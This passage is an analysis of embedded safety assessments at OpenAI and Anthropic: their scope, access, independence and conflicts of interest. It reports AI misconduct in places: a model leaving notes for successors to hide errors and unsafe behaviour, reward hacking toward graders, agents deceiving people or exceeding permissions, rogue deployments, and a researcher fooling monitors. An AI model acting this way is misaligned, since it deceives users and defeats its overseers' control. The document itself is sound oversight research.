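Charnock and colleagues also think that embedding can make deeper access safer for the developer, because an assessor who uses the developer's own computers in its offices avoids some of the risk of remote access. Remote assessors need credentials that work over the internet, and attackers can steal them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had taken one of its access keys, which was for public models, and had later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

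Embedding exposes developers to other risks. Assessors may overhear conversations or see systems outside the scope of their work, and employees may tell them things over lunch that they have never told management. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Similarly, some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised.

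The legal risk is harder to control. A court can demand an assessor's records, as when a federal court ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for an embedded assessment could therefore create evidence against itself, which a competitor can avoid doing by refusing. This was a practical concern for OpenAI by November. ITPro reported that California sued the company at about the time it announced its embedded programme, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 showing a "loss of control". OpenAI's public statements do not link the terms it offered assessors to the lawsuit.

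### Anthropic's scheme

Anthropic followed Amodei's pledge in October with a three-tier scheme. Six METR researchers were to have employee-level access. Anthropic could redact some material from their reports but could not veto publication. The scheme also gave the consulting firm Accenture a role.

Giving up the veto was a concession, because Anthropic had kept one over the review of its risk report that METR published on 20 October.

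Employee-level access suits the aim that Amodei stated. Suppose a safety framework requires a particular test before launch, and a manager messages staff to skip it. The developer is unlikely to give an assessor that message. An assessor who wants to know whether a company follows its rules therefore has to be able to search for evidence the company hasn't provided. The same access would add little for an assessor who only has to rerun a test.

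### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. They cover models in training and internal use, and OpenAI gives each assessor the access it thinks the task needs. ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to make the agreements. This conclusion goes further than OpenAI's statement, which cites the White House accord as one of several reasons.

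Apollo Research has the most precisely defined task. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that comes to about 100 weeks of one person's work, compared with three in Anthropic's March pilot and fewer than four in the Hugging Face investigation. The team will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. The four claims it will assess are that:

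- training did not give models an incentive for subversion
- strong tests and red teaming do not elicit it
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without revealing it in its written reasoning, a search that finds no subversion is only weak evidence that there was none. Apollo could therefore examine every flagged incident and still be unsure about the third claim.

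Earlier findings gave some reason to doubt that the answers would all be reassuring. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, mentions a finding OpenAI had published about GPT-5.6 Sol. During training, the model began to leave instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo and OpenAI had also jointly found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

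Apollo will receive relevant code, datasets and training run results, including the model's available reasoning and its rewards. It can also send prompts to intermediate checkpoints. The access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad.

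Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, according to its terms as quoted by Zvi. Both will include the questions it could not assess. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For instance, if an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as logs, before publishing that. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

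METR's first assessment will be an open-ended search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits on access and resources, and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Like the other assessors, it can publish its findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

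Searching a large training run is sensible, because a reward that encourages bad behaviour should have its effect there. But the Hugging Face attack took place during a test with hundreds of agents, and a search of one training run could easily miss behaviour that appears only in such conditions. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of monitoring, but had not settled its scope as of November.

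Transluce will review the tests OpenAI runs after post-training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Post-training shapes how a model behaves once it has learned from a large body of text. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the assessment is mainly a methodology review. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will be able to use a handful of models, read their raw chains of thought, and study selected tests, many transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They will also be able to run some tests of their own.

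Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions of non-public information and the ban on results about internal-only models. The ban could hide an important finding. If OpenAI's tests caught deception well in released models but badly in a newer model that only its staff use, Transluce could publish only the good result. It would still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation.

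The pilot also leaves out how OpenAI uses its test results. Transluce may find the tests excellent without learning whether a bad result would delay a launch. OpenAI and Transluce intend to cover this in a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

Goodfire's agreement is the hardest to recognise as an assessment. Its researchers will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire describes its access as "deep", a word that Mother Jones criticises as vague. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on, but OpenAI has not asked it to judge any particular claim. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right, though it may still make the models safer.

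### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". In an announcement summarised by UA.News, Apollo calls its pilot a first step towards broader rights. OpenAI added in a footnote that METR's scope is "less expansive" than that of the alignment assessment METR had proposed.

In October, METR published a proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include training code and the company's simulation tools. According to Zvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as its example. The first phase of the agreement covers one training run.

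OpenAI's stated reasons for limits apply to the programme as a whole. It cites the lack of standards for such work and the need to balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the independence of the assessments. It also calls the agreements a first phase. These are plausible reasons to start small, but they would have been just as plausible in September, when Altman made a pledge without mentioning them.

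The restrictions on talking to staff have drawn particular criticism. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. An employee worried about a safety problem may well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

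Apollo's six researchers inside OpenAI have less freedom to approach staff than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, even though METR was not embedded at Anthropic.

The restrictions matter more for some assessments than others. None of the assessors can read internal messages. Transluce has little need to, because it can judge most of a test's quality from the test, its results and a conversation with the people who wrote it. The restriction limits Apollo more, because its third claim concerns what models have done during internal use, and the first sign of strange behaviour may be a puzzled message from one engineer to another.

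Zvi points out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers checking this the main job of an embedded evaluator, and it was also Amodei's stated aim. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, similarly wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He concluded that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

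OpenAI had recently dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, so he has inside knowledge and a possible grievance. One of the other two, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni's account is more informative than Korbak's conclusion about OpenAI's intentions because it describes something he saw.

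One fair objection to the critics is that employees can't see everything either, and a company may reasonably keep most of its staff away from its most sensitive code. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by comparing assessors with employees who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. But such an employee would not need permission to talk to a colleague, so even by this lower standard, the November agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

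### The two programmes compared

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle before an assessment starts, and recommend an answer to each. The table compares their recommendations with OpenAI's agreements.

| Question | Recommendation of Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on them, and model alignment | Mainly alignment and the detection of subversion; a wider assessment of monitoring still under discussion |
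| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the access of employees who do similar work | From selected models, data and documents, and from staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Transluce six weeks, Apollo four months |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes | In agreed periods; a second visit by Transluce intended for early 2027 |
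| What terms apply? | Terms agreed in advance; the developer gives reasons if it refuses a request | Separate terms for each assessor; OpenAI decides Transluce's requests for more access |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Apollo two reports, Transluce one; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Who hears serious concerns? | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and in future the government | For Transluce, OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

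The gap in the first row is the most surprising. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions in July, yet none of the agreements is mainly about those restrictions. The monitors that Apollo and METR will examine can only detect an agent's misbehavior. Security controls are supposed to stop the agent from doing damage, so someone should probably test them too.

Anthropic's scheme comes closer to the recommendations on access, because the six METR researchers have the same level of access as employees. It also comes closer on duration, if Anthropic keeps Amodei's promise of an ongoing arrangement. Developers constantly change their monitoring, tools and permissions, so a weakness can return after it has been fixed. An assessor who stays can test the repair and retest it after the next change, which isn't possible on a short visit.

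The two companies' publication terms are harder to rank. Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable. But both companies can redact, and a report may lose much of its value if the developer removes the evidence and leaves the conclusion. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to say whether redactions are material to their conclusions, which Apollo and Transluce have the right to do.

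OpenAI's terms give Transluce a good way to escalate concerns. If OpenAI's managers don't resolve a concern, Transluce can take it directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so it can compare Transluce's full findings with what OpenAI published. Charnock and colleagues name both this committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as suitable bodies for this role.

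Continuous assessment at several companies would need many more assessors than now exist. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that organisations might have to move people off pre-release testing. Money may be less of an obstacle, at least for METR, which reported in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. Hiring and training people who can do this work will take longer.

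### The position in December

Neither Apollo nor Transluce could have completed its pilot by early December. Transluce's six-week pilot was only just due to begin and would run until about mid-January 2027. Apollo did not announce a start date, but even if its four-month pilot began on the day it was announced, it would not end until mid-March.

Doubts about Apollo's pilot had grown in the meantime. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, dated 4 December, reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment, so Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale, the safety group whose founder had criticised the programme in November, also doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive finding. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and its report does not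 make entirely clear whether OpenAI imposed new limits or Apollo was describing limits it had accepted in November.

Apollo could give this warning because it had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions publicly. If its reports leave one of the four claims undecided, readers can tell whether the evidence was ambiguous or OpenAI withheld it.

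## Does it matter that the developer picks the question and often pays?

A developer that wants credibility can commission an assessment that is unlikely to embarrass it. It chooses the assessor, asks a question to which it expects a favorable answer, gives only the access this question requires, and has a say in the wording of the result. Readers can still get the wrong idea of how dangerous the model is, even if every finding the assessor publishes is true.

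Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model that scored 57 suspects the model is much better at explaining failed experiments. The developer could commission only a rerun of the 100 questions, then truthfully announce that independent experts had confirmed a score below the threshold.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, made a similar objection to the company's November agreements. It argued that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what assessors examine, or be able to dictate different terms to each.

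### Four channels of influence

A developer can influence an assessment by choosing the assessor, narrowing the scope or controlling publication. It can also benefit from the assessor's fear of losing access, even if it never makes a threat.

A developer can influence an assessment by choosing who does it, even when every candidate is honest. Competent assessors differ in how strict they are, and a developer that knows their past work can hire a lenient one. Sometimes it can choose individuals too. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are proper reasons for screening, but a developer could misuse the same power to keep out a known critic.

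Narrowing the scope is harder to condemn, because every assessment needs limits. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI but got to examine only one training run, which may well be the best place to start.

A clean report can be much weaker evidence when the developer chooses which reports to publish. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious fault, and an assessor would find such a fault 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. One clean report lowers the reader's estimate to about 29%. But if the developer commissions three independent assessments and publishes only a clean one, it will get at least one clean report 78% of the time even when the fault exists (1 − 0.6³). A reader who knew about this practice could lower the estimate only to about 44%.

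There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has done this. But under the strictest of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, an assessor with an unfavourable result would have needed the company's permission to publish it.

### Auditors of polluting plants in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from environmental regulation. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

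The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. The researchers put 233 plants, chosen at random, into the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
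- Independent agencies revisited randomly chosen plants to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. The better audits also led the plants to reduce their pollution.

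The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked at the same time, so the difference between the two groups of plants doesn't show how much each change contributed. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that payment alone corrupts auditors.

The comparison with AI has other limits. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions against a legal limit and show that an auditor lied, but many AI assessments end in a judgment on which honest experts could disagree. Gujarat's auditors also reported false numbers, whereas the main worry about AI assessors is that they will publish true findings on questions convenient for the developer. And some AI assessors have given developers bad news. Apollo Research was under contract with Anthropic when it advised the company not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4.

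Random checks are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. If an assessor marks 100 test runs and gets five wrong in the developer's favour, a second assessor who re-marks 20 of the 100 runs, chosen at random, has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the errors. The second assessor should work from the saved transcripts, because a model that repeats a task may behave differently. Randomly assigning assessors would be harder, since only a few organisations can test a model's knowledge of virology.

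### Payment and other ties

Some assessors, including Transluce and METR, decline payment from the developers they assess. METR relies on donors, and its *Progress Report* (2026) credits their support for recent hiring.

Declining payment doesn't remove every conflict of interest. NPR reported that METR had disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it gets free use of models and works on unreleased ones. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Some people directly involved in the project the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR says it has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that balances the skills a project needs against possible bias.

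METR says it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, partly because it depends on good relations with companies. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but METR listed this as an effect of its relationships with companies. Evidently even an unpaid assessor can feel pressure to be gentle, so control over access may matter more than payment.

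Accenture's conflict of interest is more conventional. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would provide embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not acknowledge the potential conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

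Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the standard warning about such arrangements in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accenture gains when businesses adopt Claude, which makes it a poor choice to judge whether Anthropic is careful. Nobody has shown that Accenture softened a finding about Anthropic, but Anthropic should at least have disclosed the relationship in its announcement.

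Ownership can create larger conflicts of interest than fees. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors who used to work for AI companies may still hold shares they can't yet sell. In his post on the November agreements, Zvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible sale of that size would matter far more to its owners than an assessment fee.

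### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on a developer's employees, who can tell them what the official documents leave out. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about the reasons, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

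Korbak, who had dealt with the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was different, and said in posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

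Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to the inbox for work and later couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said that all three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its investigation found a breach that the researchers' open letter did not mention. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with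 raising safety concerns, and said it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI's October statement did not specify the further breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and may have legal reasons not to give details. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, because employees don't know what the three did wrong.

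In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, considers whether OpenAI writes clear and good rules a key early test of the company. OpenAI told the press that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its November agreement with Apollo at least makes the limits on such contact explicit.

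Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That did not happen, at least not completely, since OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR in November.

### What can be said for the developers

The agreement with METR is also evidence against the most cynical view of commissioned assessments. OpenAI invited METR back even though METR and Redwood Research had revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack in August, which was very embarrassing for the company. A developer that wants public trust has a reason to hire assessors who sometimes criticise it, because the public has little reason to believe praise from an assessor who never does. METR's narrower scope in November could still reflect caution by OpenAI, although the company gave other reasons for the limits.

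OpenAI's payments to assessors don't depend on the results, so an assessor can't earn more from an assessment by reporting favorable ones. But an assessor that gets much of its income from one developer still has a reason to please it, because the developer can hire someone else to assess its next model.

Developers are also right that some information needs protection. That justifies redacting a working attack, but not preventing assessors from looking for one. METR's Frontier Risk Report states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers who trust METR's judgment can then know whether the redactions matter without seeing the protected information.

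The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that assessors need expertise, and that experts will probably have had professional contact with the people they assess. A strict ban on personal or professional ties could leave the work to people who don't understand the models. Disclosing the ties and excluding people with the most serious conflicts of interest from a project would be more practical.

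Developers and the public also share an interest in finding faults early. For example, after the UK AI Security Institute bypassed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI changed them before launch. This shared interest is strongest when faults are easy to fix and the results are private. It weakens when a fault would delay a launch, and may disappear when only the decision to publish remains. Developer control is therefore less worrying when an assessment is mainly for the company's own engineers than when the company plans to cite it in public.

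### Producing facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, has proposed several distinctions that help explain when a developer's influence does the most harm. One separates assessors who produce new facts from those who analyse evidence. UK AISI produces facts when it measures a model's hacking ability, while METR mainly analyses evidence when it reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports.

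A developer can influence an assessor who produces facts by limiting the tests, for example by providing only a version of the model that refuses many questions. An assessor who analyses evidence is more vulnerable to omissions, because the developer supplies most of the facts. Shlegeris expects developers to keep supplying most of them, because outsiders will probably need to produce only a small share of the facts relevant to the risk.

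He thinks the two jobs may require different skills and finds it strange that people so often combine them, as Brundage and colleagues do in their proposal. For instance, he doesn't see much benefit in having the people who test a company's computer security work for the organisation that makes the overall assessment. Separating the jobs might also make the assessment more independent, because a developer would have to influence two organisations to control both the facts and the conclusion.

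Shlegeris also distinguishes between public conclusions based on public evidence and those based on private evidence. He calls producing the second kind "evidence-laundering", but doesn't mean the term as a criticism. His test is whether the conclusion relies on facts that the report doesn't state. METR's confirmation in 2025 that Anthropic's redactions were reasonable seems to count as evidence-laundering, because readers couldn't see what Anthropic had redacted.

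The assessor can also hold private facts, as Shlegeris says of dangerous-capability tests by METR and UK AISI. Secret test questions are harder for developers to game, but readers can't judge their quality.

Conflicts of interest matter most when the evidence is private, because readers have to rely on the assessor's judgment. If the assessor publishes its evidence, skeptical readers can check its reasoning. An assessor that uses only public evidence doesn't need the developer's permission, which largely removes the four channels of influence, although the developer can still decide what to make public.

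An assessor has to decide how to rate a company that discloses little. AI Lab Watch once rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it. Shlegeris reports that some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result. Giving low ratings for nondisclosure encourages companies to disclose more, but the ratings may not reflect the actual risk. If the assessor instead bases the rating on its best guess, a company with unusually poor security gets a better rating by disclosing nothing.

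Shlegeris says Redwood mostly does not fear losing access, because it depends little on official relationships with developers. Losing those relationships would be unfortunate but would not threaten its survival. Losing access would do much more harm to an organisation whose main work is testing unreleased models.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR reversed the usual arrangement by setting the question itself, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also asked how well such a group could withstand attempts to detect it and shut it down.

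Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models between mid-February and mid-March 2026, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests, public sources and findings from a METR researcher who had attacked Anthropic's monitoring. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies on which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

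METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It expected more robust ones to become considerably more plausible in the following months. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or to make it look finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

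METR could also publish findings that a company might prefer to leave out. Its researcher had disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR added that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they might for an AI agent. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to evade them. An assessor asked only whether Anthropic's monitors worked might have published just one of these findings.

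No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This left the companies little control over what was published, with two exceptions. METR explicitly noted redactions only when it considered the missing material highly relevant. It also let any company withdraw without public disclosure before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company started the process and then left.

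The project did more to limit developers' influence over the question than any earlier commissioned assessment described here, because all four companies faced the same one. It did much less to address the fear of losing access. METR let companies withdraw silently, partly to maintain good relations, and avoided inviting prominent comparisons between them. According to Shlegeris, such comparisons put pressure on developers to improve but also make it more damaging for them to share bad news. METR chose to learn more about the overall danger, so readers can't use the report to decide which of the four companies is safest.

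### Disclosure, pooled funding and assurance levels

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a standard for minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. Several assessors have voluntarily adopted it, and it includes questions about an assessment's conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra, for example, shows readers how little time it had. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced its scope to fit, but it received only four.

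Disclosing an assessment's scope can show readers that it is narrow, but doesn't make it broader. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Assessors could gain some bargaining power by jointly refusing any test that falls below an agreed minimum standard. A developer might respond by hiring someone less careful, so this would work only if nearly all the credible assessors in a field took part.

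Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated that this would come to $10 million to $50 million a year for each top company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so contributions from several companies could support a few organisations of that size.

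If the fund were independent, it would stop developers from influencing assessments through their choice of assessor. Koivula and Tlaie want a non-profit to run it, but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, set it up with initial money from its members. They would also rotate assessors after a set period, which might be difficult in fields with only one or two qualified teams. The fund would protect assessors from losing income if they displeased a developer, but the developer would still control access to the model. Their plan also includes a protected channel for reporting interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate. These measures would help if someone had the power to impose the sanctions.

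Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can support. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, and so have an interest in a larger role for outside assessors.

| Level | What the audit offers | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Starting point for all frontier AI |
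| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

These levels mainly address narrow scope. A developer could still commission a limited audit, but it would have to report the lower level, and readers would know that the auditor had taken more on trust. The levels wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. To address that problem, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. OpenAI's protocols for its November programme also cover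 waiting periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would have reason to fear being too lenient as well as too strict. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

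None of these remedies fully removes assessors' fear of losing access, because developers can still refuse to admit them. From 2028, Illinois's law will give auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need, but the developer will choose the auditor. A pooled fund would take away that choice without creating a right to access. Legislators could combine the two, so that a developer couldn't replace a strict auditor or deny it access.
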